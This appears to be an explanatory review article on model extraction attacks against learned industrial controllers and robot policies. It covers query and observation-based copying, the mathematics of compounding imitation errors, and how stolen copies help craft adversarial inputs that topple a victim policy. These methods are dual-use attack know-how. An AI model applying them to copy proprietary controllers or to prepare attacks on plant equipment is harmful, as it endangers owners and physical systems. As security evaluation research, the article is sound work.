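# Functionality Stealing of Industrial Control and Robot Policies, and How to Evaluate Their Security

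## What is functionality stealing, and what is there to steal in a learned controller?

Functionality stealing is an attack in which someone trains a copy of a machine-learning model without seeing its code or parameters. The attacker submits inputs to the model, records its outputs and fits a second model to those records. Researchers also call this model stealing or model extraction. Most of them have studied attacks on image classifiers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, review attacks across vision, language, audio and graph data. Fewer researchers have studied whether the attack also succeeds against learned controllers, which are programs that open valves or move robot arms and have learned their behaviour from experience. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a dissertation from the doctoral programme of Bosch Research,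 studied control systems because they matter to Bosch's own applications.

### A controller that learns

For example, a controller might set two valves on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. One valve controls the steam that heats the column, and the other controls the liquid that leaves it. Every few seconds, instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and the liquid level. These readings make up the state. The controller responds with an action, which is an opening for each valve. The column then moves to a new state that depends on the action and on other changes, such as a change in the feed. The column and its surroundings are the controller's environment.

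A controller's policy, π, is the rule that maps a state s to an action a, so a = π(s). The environment then determines the next state, s′ = f(s, a).

A conventional controller uses a short formula for this. The most common one, PID control, computes the valve opening from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, using three numbers that an engineer tunes. A learned controller replaces the formula with a function, often a neural network, that has far more adjustable numbers, and reinforcement learning sets them by trial and error. The engineer defines a reward, which scores each step. For the column, it might give points while the liquid stays near its target level and deduct points for using steam. One run of the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The training algorithm runs many episodes, varies the actions and shifts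 the policy towards actions that led to a higher return, so nobody has to know the right valve opening for a given state beforehand.

A trained policy also affects which states occur. Under good control, the column stays close to the target level nearly all the time and hardly ever runs dry or floods. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs while the policy runs, and much of the difficulty of copying a policy depends on this distribution.

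### Why a policy is expensive

Few plant owners would let an untrained program experiment on a live column, so training usually starts in a simulator, which someone has to build. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) list the main costs of a reliable policy as expertise in training, precise simulation and real-world testing.

The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia illustrates the work involved in building learned controllers. The oil company Aramco and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa put several of them in charge of the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the engineers first built a detailed simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and tested how they handled disturbances and operating limits. They then introduced the controllers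 one part of the unit at a time, and finally connected them to the existing control system, whose safety interlocks stayed in force. The learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), needs no predefined model of the process, but the engineers still needed the simulator.

Someone who copies the finished policy skips nearly all of this. Training the copy requires only examples of what the original does, with no reward function or simulator. The policy may also be valuable. The companies report preliminary savings at Fadhili of 10–15% in steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity. Nobody outside the project has confirmed those savings, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

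### Where learned controllers run

Zhuang and colleagues cite three examples of reinforcement learning in control: DeepMind's data-centre cooling, a throttle valve in combustion engines, and the Festo Robotino XT, a wheeled research robot. The papers on the last two date from 2013 and 2014. Better-documented cases have since come from the process industries, and the ones that follow are from Yokogawa.

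The earliest deployment was on a column much like the one described above. For 35 days in January and February 2022, FKDPP controlled two valves on a distillation column for butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The company formally adopted the controller in March 2023 and reported that it held the liquid level with 40% less steam than manual operation. Fadhili followed in 2025. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the announcement to 29 October.

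In November 2026 Yokogawa made reinforcement-learning control a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system. The policy runs as a block inside the field control station, the computer that executes the plant's control loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. This account, like the details of the Yokkaichi trial, comes from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). It deserves some caution because software agents write the site's articles, which are published without a human reading them first. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, which indicates how far the function could spread but not how many plants have switched it on.

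Plenty of industrial AI falls outside this category. Also in November 2026, the chemical company Evonik Oxeno announced AI models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* explains that operators review the recommendations before changing anything. An attacker could try to copy such a model too, but it predicts and advises while a person decides how to set the valve, whereas at Fadhili the policy makes that decision.

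Learned controllers run real equipment, though the public record consists mostly of one vendor's announcements about one algorithm, FKDPP. As its name indicates, FKDPP builds on kernel functions, whereas Zhuang and colleagues attacked neural networks. In principle, this difference should matter little to an attacker who uses only inputs and outputs, but that is only an expectation.

### Query, then train

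The attack began with online prediction services. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined cloud platforms where a customer could train a model and charge others for each prediction. Anyone with an account could send inputs and receive predictions, but not see the model itself. A modest number of predictions was enough to reconstruct simple models.

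Logistic regression shows why. It outputs a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w a list of d weights and β a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query yields one linear equation in w and β, so d + 1 random queries will almost always determine all d + 1 unknowns. On Amazon's service, the researchers extracted one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries. Decision trees required a different method and took up to 4,013 queries on the BigML platform. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts, and all these copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When a service returned only a category, copies of several types of model still matched the originals on over 99% of the input space, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

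A controller typically outputs numbers, such as a valve opening, which carry more information than a category. If its control law were linear, the same algebra would recover it directly. Large neural networks are harder to recover. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on complex image classifiers and got results no better than chance.

The attack copies the victim model's behaviour without trying to recover its parameters. The attacker first sends inputs to the victim F and records its outputs. A budget of B queries gives B labelled examples, {(x₁, F(x₁)), …, (x_B, F(x_B))}. The attacker then trains a reasonably large network to reproduce the recorded outputs, using ordinary supervised learning. For a classifier, this means minimising the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another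 and is zero when they are identical.

The attacker needed to know surprisingly little. One victim model recognised 200 species of birds, and another graded diabetic eye disease. The attacker's pictures came from general collections such as ImageNet, whose categories, by Orekondy and colleagues' count, covered 1% of the bird classes and none of the disease grades. Yet random images from a different distribution than the victim's training data could produce a copy that performed well, even when its architecture differed from the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. Both the 2016 setting and Knockoff Nets remain standard attacks, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses both for its experiments.

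A policy takes states as inputs and returns actions. Supervised training on pairs of states and actions is called behavioural cloning. The attacker trains a copy to minimise the average gap between its actions and the victim policy's over some collection of states. Choosing those states is the hard part. Photographs for copying an image classifier are easy to find, but an outsider may not even know the range of a plant's sensor readings. Zhuang and colleagues designed their attack, Stealthy Imitation, for that situation.

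### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is how well the copy does the victim's task, and fidelity is how closely its answers match the victim's, including the wrong ones. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, a copy that is never wrong will agree with it only 95% of the time.

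For controllers, return takes the place of accuracy. The usual score is the return ratio, which is the copied policy's average return divided by the victim's, after subtracting a floor value where returns are negative. Two policies might hold the column at the same level with the same amount of steam, and so have a ratio close to 1, even though they seldom move the valves the same way. Such a copy would satisfy a competitor who wants a working controller, but it would be less useful to a saboteur who wants to predict how the victim will react to a falsified sensor reading. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance, and fidelity matters most for reconnaissance.

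Perfect fidelity, which they call functional equivalence, means the same output for every possible input. They achieved it for two-layer networks using only queries and outputs of very high numerical precision. They also proved that it is impractical for some networks. A network can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of its input space, and the number of queries needed to find that region can grow exponentially with the network's width. A controller with a special emergency response to one rare combination of readings would pose a milder version of this problem, because a copy could match it through months of normal operation and still lack that response.

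Randomness in training also limits how closely a copy can match the victim. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copy reached at most 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all the victim's training data and settings.

Functionality stealing is different from stealing the model file. A thief who takes the file from a server, or reads it out of the controller's memory, has the exact parameters and doesn't need queries. Queries alone can't determine those parameters, because many different files can produce the same policy. In a common type of network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. For hardware in the field, side-channel attacks are an intermediate route. They infer a network's structure or weights from physical traces of the computation,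 such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) covers these attacks. Encrypting the stored file helps protect it from theft but doesn't stop an attacker from querying the controller, which has to respond to its inputs to be useful.

### The legitimate relatives

Engineers often train copies of models legitimately. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", usually so that the result will fit on cheaper hardware. The developer normally has the teacher's training data and can often look inside the teacher. A typical training objective rewards the student for matching both the correct answers and a softened version of the teacher's output, which the developer computes from the teacher's raw internal scores. The owner's consent doesn't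 itself change the training procedure, but the attacker in Knockoff Nets has neither the correct answers nor the raw scores, and must use the victim's final outputs on inputs gathered elsewhere. Orekondy and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a special case of their problem in which the attacker already knows the task, the data and the model.

Stealing a policy most closely resembles imitation learning, the field where behavioural cloning began, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of a human or artificial expert performing it. The expert acts in the real environment, so the recordings contain the states that matter, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. An attacker who can only query a policy has to guess those states.

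## Why do methods built for image classifiers not carry over to controllers?

The Knockoff Nets attack needed only general photographs to copy a bird classifier, and any photograph is at least a valid input. Suitable states for an unfamiliar distillation column are much harder to guess. Even a good collection of states would not be enough, because a copied controller also has to handle the states that its own mistakes lead to.

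### Inputs without a known range

Pixel values in an ordinary digital image range from 0 to 255, whatever the picture shows, and some attacks depend on this. One such attack, data-free model extraction (DFME), uses no photographs. It trains a second network, the generator, to produce images on which the victim's and the copy's outputs differ, because the copy learns most from those. The generator's last step is tanh, a function that maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1. Pixel values can be rescaled to the same interval, so every image the generator produces is valid.

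Sensor readings have no common scale. A column's state might contain a temperature of 78 °C, a pressure of 1.2 bar and a liquid level of 0.4 metres. The same pressure is 120,000 in pascals. The attacker in the study by Zhuang and colleagues doesn't know what each reading measures or its units. Zhuang and colleagues left out controllers that take camera images because the range of those inputs is usually known.

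An attacker who guesses too wide a range for each reading wastes queries, and the share of realistic queries falls exponentially as the number of readings grows. Suppose each guessed range contains the true range and is ten times as wide. If the attacker samples evenly, one query in ten would be realistic for a controller with one reading. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot on which Zhuang and colleagues tested their attack, has 11 readings, so one query in 100 billion would be realistic.

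Even an attacker who knows the correct range of each reading will generate many impossible states by sampling the readings independently. In a boiling liquid, for example, temperature and pressure rise together, so most random pairs of the two are physically impossible. Zhuang and colleagues also found strong correlations in their simulated robots, but their attack worked reasonably well without accounting for them. When they deliberately gave the attacker slightly wrong distributions, errors in the spread of the readings harmed the attack less than errors in their centre.

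The difficulty varies a lot between systems. A natural first guess is that every reading has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between the victim's real states and this guess was 2.68 for Hopper but 19.55 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a simulated Panda robot arm, the guess was so close that the researchers started the attack from a worse one to leave room for improvement. The guess might be equally good for any controller whose designers rescale the readings first, provided the attacker can submit the rescaled values.

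Removing tanh from the DFME generator lets it reach larger values but doesn't direct the search. The victim and the copy disagree at endless points in an unlimited space, and the generator can keep finding them without getting closer to the states the plant visits. Zhuang and colleagues tried several such adaptations, and all of them produced copies with low returns.

### A controller with two readings

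A very small controller shows how much the range matters. Its output is u = −(2x₁ + 0.5x₂), clipped to [−1, 1], so anything below −1 becomes −1 and anything above 1 becomes 1, much as a valve can't open further than fully open. The attacker knows the form of this rule but not the two gains, 2 and 0.5.

The query (0.1, 0) returns −0.2, so the first gain is 0.2/0.1 = 2. The query (0, 1) returns −0.5, so the second gain is 0.5. These two queries are enough to recover the controller exactly. At (10, 10), however, the formula gives −25 but the controller returns −1. From this query, the attacker learns only the sign of the output and that the gains add up to at least 0.1.

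If the attacker draws both readings uniformly from −1 to 1, half the queries return an unclipped answer. The share falls to 5% for a range of −10 to 10, and to 0.5% for −100 to 100.

In this example, the attacker can recover from a bad starting point by halving it repeatedly. Starting from (10, 10), the fifth halving gives (0.3125, 0.3125), where the controller returns −0.78125, and the attacker can calculate that the gains add up to 2.5. This works only because the controller's responsive region surrounds zero. If the first reading were a raw temperature with a target of 78, halving would lead away from the responsive region, and the attacker would first have to find the region's centre for each reading.

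Queries can also be too small to produce a visible response. Suppose x₁ is a pressure deviation that the controller receives in pascals, while the attacker assumes it is in bar. A gain of 2 per bar is 0.00002 per pascal, so a query of 0.1 changes the output by 0.000002. If the controller rounds its answers to three decimals, the attacker sees no change.

### Answers without probabilities

The neural networks that Zhuang and colleagues attacked limit their actions with tanh, which flattens gradually. An internal value of 1 becomes 0.76, and 3 becomes 0.995. A value of 10 becomes about four billionths less than 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. An attacker can recover the internal value from a moderate output but can't tell 10 from 1,000.

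When the attack estimates the victim's states, it discards query-action pairs in which the action is exactly 1 or −1. The researchers took such an action as a hint that the query lay outside normal operation, because most control systems avoid extreme actions, which can easily cause instability. This assumption seems reasonable for a walking robot, but less so for a valve that is normally fully closed.

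A classifier for 200 bird species can return 200 probabilities, and the smaller ones help indicate which species the network treats as similar. The controllers in this study returned only three to six numbers, which together described one action. These numbers don't show whether a different action would have been nearly as good or disastrous. Some of the victim networks calculate a distribution over possible actions but return only its mean.

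For behavioural cloning, Zhuang and colleagues therefore scored the numerical gap between actions with the Huber loss. This loss is half the squared gap when the gap is below 1, and the gap minus 0.5 when it is larger, which gives a few very wrong answers less influence on training than squaring every gap would.

Agreement also needs a new definition, because for continuous actions a percentage of agreement is meaningful only with a stated tolerance. Two classifiers agree when they name the same category, but two controllers that set a valve to 0.5000 and 0.5001 do the same job without ever agreeing exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can have a small error and still never agree exactly. For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner who sees n exact samples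 can reduce the typical error to about 1/n and still, in the worst case, have no chance of predicting the exact value at a new point.

### Errors that change the next input

A copied classifier that agrees with its victim 99% of the time will disagree on about ten of 1,000 images. Those errors don't affect the other 990 answers, because no image depends on an earlier answer. But when a copied controller makes a mistake, the column moves to a different state, and the copy has to choose its next action from there.

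Suppose a copied controller also agrees with its victim at 99% of steps, within some tolerance, and that the steps are independent. The chance of 1,000 steps without a deviation is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. On average, the first deviation comes at step 100. If the controller acts every four seconds, 1,000 steps take 67 minutes, so the copy will almost certainly deviate within about an hour.

What this costs depends on what happens after the deviation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out a limit on the damage:

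J(copy) ≤ J(victim) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1, so a low J means a high return. T is the number of steps in the run. ε is the probability that the copy's action differs from the victim's, over the states the victim visits. If ε stays the same, doubling T quadruples the possible extra cost.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why total loss can grow with the square of the run length T. The copy first deviates at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, the expected total loss is at most roughly T²ε, and it never exceeds T because each step adds at most 1. For a run of 1,000 steps, the sums are as follows.

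| Agreement per step | Chance of no deviation | Steps lost if the copy recovers at once | Steps lost if the copy never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |

At 99% agreement, the formula bounds the extra cost at 10,000, but the total cost of a run is at most 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T, which here means agreement above 99.9%.

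The table also shows that, with 99% agreement, the copy could lose ten steps or 901, depending on how well it recovers from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, but prove a milder limit of uTε, where u is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the victim takes over immediately afterwards. When the victim can repair a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

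In the milder limit, however, ε is the error rate over the states that the *copy* visits, so the copy also has to act well after it has gone off course. Ross and colleagues designed a training method for this, DAgger, which runs the copy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the copy reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again. An attacker with black-box access can query the victim in the same way, but needs the environment or a good simulator to find out which states the copy reaches. Even then, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that querying the expert can't improve on behavioural cloning in the worst case.

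### When feedback absorbs the error

Controllers are designed to correct deviations, and a copy that can also do this will correct many of the deviations it causes. It can therefore differ from the victim without failing. The hypothetical example below shows a mismatch that leads to failure and one that does not.

Let x be a plant's distance from its target. Without control, x grows by 20% at every step, so the next value is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's action. The victim uses u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x and halves the distance each time. Now compare two copies:

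- A biased copy uses u = −0.65x + 0.01. The plant then follows x′ = 0.55x + 0.01 and settles about 0.022 from the target.
- A weak copy uses u = −0.15x. The plant then follows x′ = 1.05x, and the distance grows by 5% at every step.

Suppose the attacker tests both copies on states the victim usually visits, where x stays within 0.001 of zero. The biased copy's actions are wrong by about 0.01 and the weak copy's by at most 0.00055, so the weak copy looks at least 18 times as accurate. But if both copies run the plant from x = 0.001, the weak copy will be 0.13 from the target after 100 steps and, unless something limits it, 17 away after 200. The biased copy holds the plant steady, even though its action was wrong at every state in the test.

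Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of the favourable case. Suppose that, with the copy in charge, the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least as fast as Cρᵗ over t steps, where ρ < 1, and that the copy's action changes at most L times as much as the state. For costs that change no faster than the state and action, the extra cost over a run is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total gap between the two policies' actions on the victim's states. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the run, and is about 5.9 for the biased copy.

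An attacker who doesn't know the plant can't tell whether a copied controller will keep it stable. The paper's main result concerns this uncertainty, and its proof uses pairs of plants, each with its own expert controller. Each plant is stable without control and remains stable under its own expert, but the other plant's expert would destabilise it. The learner sees too few recordings to tell which plant is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe but would imitate either expert poorly. If the learner imitates well with a smooth policy that has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise, that policy destabilises one of the two plants.

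In the worst case, the error in operation is then at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, where H is the number of steps (T above), up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the plant can also be unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the error.

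When the researchers simulated one of these difficult systems, ordinary behavioural cloning strayed badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy, because the plant was stable by itself.

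These worst cases were built to be hard, and they apply to a learner who has only recordings, such as an attacker who can watch a controller but can't query it. An attacker with black-box access can also query states that the victim rarely visits. In the invented example, a single query at x = 1 would expose the weak copy, because the victim would return −0.7 and the copy would return −0.15. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple behavioural cloning avoids severe compounding if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough, which offers some support for the value of such queries. Their theorem doesn't cover queries that an attacker chooses, but the benefit probably comes from the same source, which is examples of how the victim corrects a deviation.

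### Agreement is not return

Someone who steals an image classifier can hold out some of the victim's recorded answers and compare them with the copy's, which gives a direct estimate of fidelity on that kind of image. For a controller, the same check measures the average gap between actions over whatever states the attacker happened to choose. Measuring return requires running the copy in the environment. As the biased and weak copies show, the copy with the smaller gap can be the worse controller, so an attacker without access to the environment may not know whether the theft has succeeded.

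In one experiment, Zhuang and colleagues varied the copy's architecture, using four, six or ten layers instead of three, or half as many units per layer. This had little effect on how the attack refined its estimate of the victim's states, but the copies' returns varied more. The researchers attribute the variation to compounding errors, which they say are mostly absent when the victim is an image classifier. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

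Success in some tasks also depends on only a few actions. In PandaSlide, a simulated robot arm must slide an object to a target. The attack reduced the KL divergence between the real and estimated states by 77%, yet the copy achieved only about 21% of the victim's return. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is because the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to arrive, so the copy learns mostly from actions that don't matter. If the push took five steps out of 50, a copy that never pushed but waited perfectly would fail every time, even though it matched the victim at 90% of steps.

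## What can an attacker copy by observing a policy at work, and what can the copy be used for?

An attacker who can watch a controller run can record each state and the controller's action in it. Three studies between 2019 and 2023 used such recordings to build attacks. All three tested the attacks on small simulated tasks and gave the attacker more than the recordings, usually the victim's environment or an approximate model of it.

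### A copy for preparing attacks

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, wanted a copy mainly as a tool for attacking the original with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model respond wrongly. Behzadan and Arslan Munir had reported in 2017 that adversarial examples made for one learned policy can fool another trained in the same environment. Examples made for a copy of the original policy might be even more effective against it.

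The attacker in this study tries to lower the victim's return by altering the victim's observations, and incurs a penalty of one unit for every altered step. The attacker doesn't know the victim's policy but has a replica of its environment, such as a simulator, and sees the state, action and reward at every step.

To make the copy, the researchers used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a method designed to give a learner a head start from an expert's recordings. It trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. One part of the training penalty pushes the expert's action, a_E, above the alternatives:

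J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here l is a margin, which is 0 for the expert's own action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the expert pushes left, and the network's ratings are 5.0 for left and 4.6 for right. Adding the margin raises right to 5.4, so the penalty is 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4. The penalty falls to zero once left's rating is 0.8 higher than right's. Two other parts of the penalty make the ratings consistent with the recorded rewards, and a fourth keeps the network's weights small. The copy then trains in the replica environment.

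The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The three victim policies were each trained with a different common algorithm (DQN, A2C or PPO). The researchers copied each policy using datasets of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 recorded steps.

In the first attack, another learned policy decided at each step whether to interfere. When it interfered, the victim took the action that the copy rated worst. The attacker interfered 6 to 11 times on average, and the victims lost between 478 and 491 points. CartPole normally awards one point per step and these episodes lasted up to 500 steps, so the pole fell after roughly 9 to 22 steps.

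We can learn little from this result about the quality of the copies. CartPole has only two actions, so the worst one is usually the one the victim didn't choose. The researchers also assumed that every interference succeeds, and an attacker who can always force the wrong push could probably topple the pole without a copy.

The second attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is a better test. It shifts each reading by a small fixed amount in the direction that most increases the model's error. Finding that direction requires access to the model's internals, which the attacker has for the copy but not for the victim. Behzadan and Hsu altered states until the copy changed its action, then gave the victim the same altered states. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 500 per episode, at which the victim also changed its action.

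| Recorded steps | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

With 5,000 recorded steps, the attack worked at about a third of all steps, compared with between 0.7% and 15% with 1,000 recorded steps. The study did not test whether adversarial examples from an independently trained policy would also transfer. But all the copies could practise in the same environment, so the lower success with fewer recordings suggests that the recordings made a difference. Each figure comes from a single copy, so the role of chance is unclear.

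### Inferring the training algorithm first

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (released in 2020, published in 2021), Chen, Guo and colleagues formally defined policy theft and linked it to imitation learning. Their attacker runs the victim policy in its normal environment and records states and actions. It can't alter the states or see action probabilities, and it doesn't know the victim's architecture or training algorithm.

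Chen and colleagues define an attack as successful to within (δ, ξ) if the expected returns of copy and victim differ by at most δ (accuracy) and their action distributions differ by at most ξ on average (fidelity). They then prove that a sufficiently good imitation algorithm gives such an attack. If the two policies differ on a certain number of actions, and the copy can collect at most δ in reward on that many actions, their returns differ by at most δ.

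The proof compares both policies on the same sequence of states, so it leaves out compounding errors. It also assumes that the attacker and the victim's owner choose from the same class of functions. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the two must use the same training algorithm. That is stricter than the theorem requires, since different algorithms can train the same network. In their experiments, however, copies made with the wrong algorithm rarely earned a high return, which is a better reason to identify the algorithm.

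To identify the training algorithm, they trained 50 policies of their own with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 runs of each policy. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to identify the algorithm from up to 200 consecutive actions. It was right 82.4% of the time on CartPole and, averaged over the five algorithms, 89% of the time on the video game Pong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network's lowest accuracy was 54%, for ACER on CartPole, because it often confused ACER with two related algorithms.

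These figures may be too favourable because the researchers split the recordings at random, so runs of the same policy could end up in both the training and test data. They also tested CartPole policies trained with different settings, which is closer to what an attacker would face. Accuracy was 78–80% when they changed the learning rate or training time, and 71.6% when they added a layer to the victim's network.

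The attacker then makes the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which alternates between training a discriminator and training the copy. The discriminator learns to tell the copy's sequences of states and actions from the victim's. The copy acts in the environment and receives a higher score the more the discriminator rates its sequences as being like the victim's. Unlike behavioural cloning from fixed recordings, GAIL trains the copy in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

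The attacker repeats the process until a copy's return matches the victim's. In one example with a PPO victim, the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. The 100% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report therefore describes a copy selected from several attempts. Fidelity was also high. They gave a PPO victim and its copy the same CartPole states and sampled 100 actions from each. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, was below 0.05 on 97% of the states. A policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved much less like the victim.

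In a test on Pong with 1,000 adversarial examples from each source model, between 16% and 62% of the examples fooled the victim when the source and victim shared a training algorithm, with an average of 41%. When the algorithms differed, the range was 3% to 30% and the average 13%. For PPO victims, the matching source did barely better than the best non-matching source, at 16% compared with 15%.

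The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from copying, because it doesn't include a policy trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm. The researchers attribute the gain to similar gradients in policies trained with the same algorithm. If that were the whole reason, an attacker would need the victim's recordings only to identify the algorithm.

### Candidate controllers from side information

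Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, turned to controllers of physical systems. Their attacker only watches and can't choose which states occur, yet wants a copy that is accurate in every state:

max over s of ‖π_θ̂(s) − π_θ\*(s)‖ ≤ ψ

The attacker wants an estimate θ̂ of the victim's parameters θ\* with an error of at most ψ. Recordings alone can't guarantee this accuracy, because they don't show what the victim would do in states the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore also uses side information about how the victim was trained.

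The policy is trained to maximise J(θ), the expected return with parameters θ, where later rewards count for less. The attacker knows roughly how the plant behaves and what the reward is, and can approximate J to within m̄. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and the range of its parameters.

The offline phase needs no recordings. If training ended at a maximum of J, the slope of J is zero there, so the attacker looks for all the places where the slope could be zero:

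1. The attacker lays a grid with spacing η over the possible parameter settings. At each grid point, the attacker raises one parameter at a time by a small amount c and measures how much the approximate return changes.
2. For each parameter j, the attacker fits a function to these measured slopes.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, looks for settings where every fitted slope is within e_j of zero. Each new solution should be at least a distance b from the earlier ones. The search ends when no more solutions exist.

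The margin e_j allows for errors in the fitted slope:

e_j = cL_g + 2m̄/c + ζ_j + η(L_ĝ + L_g̃)

The first term is the error from measuring a slope over a finite step c, where L_g limits how fast the true slope can change. The second comes from the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the return. The third, ζ_j, is the largest misfit at any grid point. The last accounts for error between grid points, and its two constants limit how fast the fitted and measured slopes can change.

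A smaller step c reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest at c = √(2m̄/L_g), where it equals 2√(2m̄L_g). If L_g is 1 and the attacker's estimate of the return can be off by 0.01, the margin must be at least about 0.28, however fine the grid is. A wider margin lets in more false candidates, so a poor simulator makes the offline phase less useful.

The guarantee follows in one line. Let G limit how much the policy's output can change per unit of change in its parameters, and let the attacker choose b no larger than ψ/G. At least one candidate then lies within b of the victim's parameters, so in every state

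‖π_θ̂(s) − π_θ\*(s)‖ ≤ G‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ Gb ≤ ψ

The proof requires a bounded reward and bounds on the first and second derivatives of the policy with respect to its parameters. The ReLU networks that the paper describes do not fit the derivative condition well, because their output has kinks where the first derivative jumps. The proof also requires the victim's training to have ended exactly where the slope is zero, but engineers often stop training after a fixed number of steps, perhaps only near such a point.

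The theorem shows that a good candidate exists but not which one it is, so the attacker uses the online phase to find it. The attacker watches the victim, computes what each candidate would have done in the same state, and discards any candidate whose action differs from the victim's by more than ψ. Sajid and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and on a car that has to climb out of a valley, with 25 runs of 150 observations on each task.

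| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error, ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates after the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within b of the victim's parameters | 5 | 7 |
| Average number left after 150 observations | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Largest error of a successful candidate, over sampled states | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The pendulum result is precise, but the car result is much looser. In the standard version of the car task, the action ranges from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.55 is over a quarter of the range. In one run with the car, three candidates remained, but one exceeded the accepted error in states the attacker hadn't observed. The researchers measured errors in the actions but didn't report the copies' returns.

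The method will also be hard to scale. The car's controller had three layers with 13 neurons each, which implies more than 200 parameters. A full grid with just two values per parameter would have over 10⁶⁰ points, so the experiment must have used far fewer samples. The researchers also estimated the constants in the bound from data. The successful candidates are therefore evidence that the method can work on small problems, but they don't confirm that the formal guarantee applied.

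### What each attacker must already know

| | Behzadan and Hsu | Chen and colleagues | Sajid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A replica | Access to the victim's environment | An approximate model |
| Reward | Visible at every step | Needed to train comparison policies and select the copy | Approximately known |
| Training algorithm | Unknown | Unknown, but one of five candidates | Any that ends at a maximum |
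| Architecture | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
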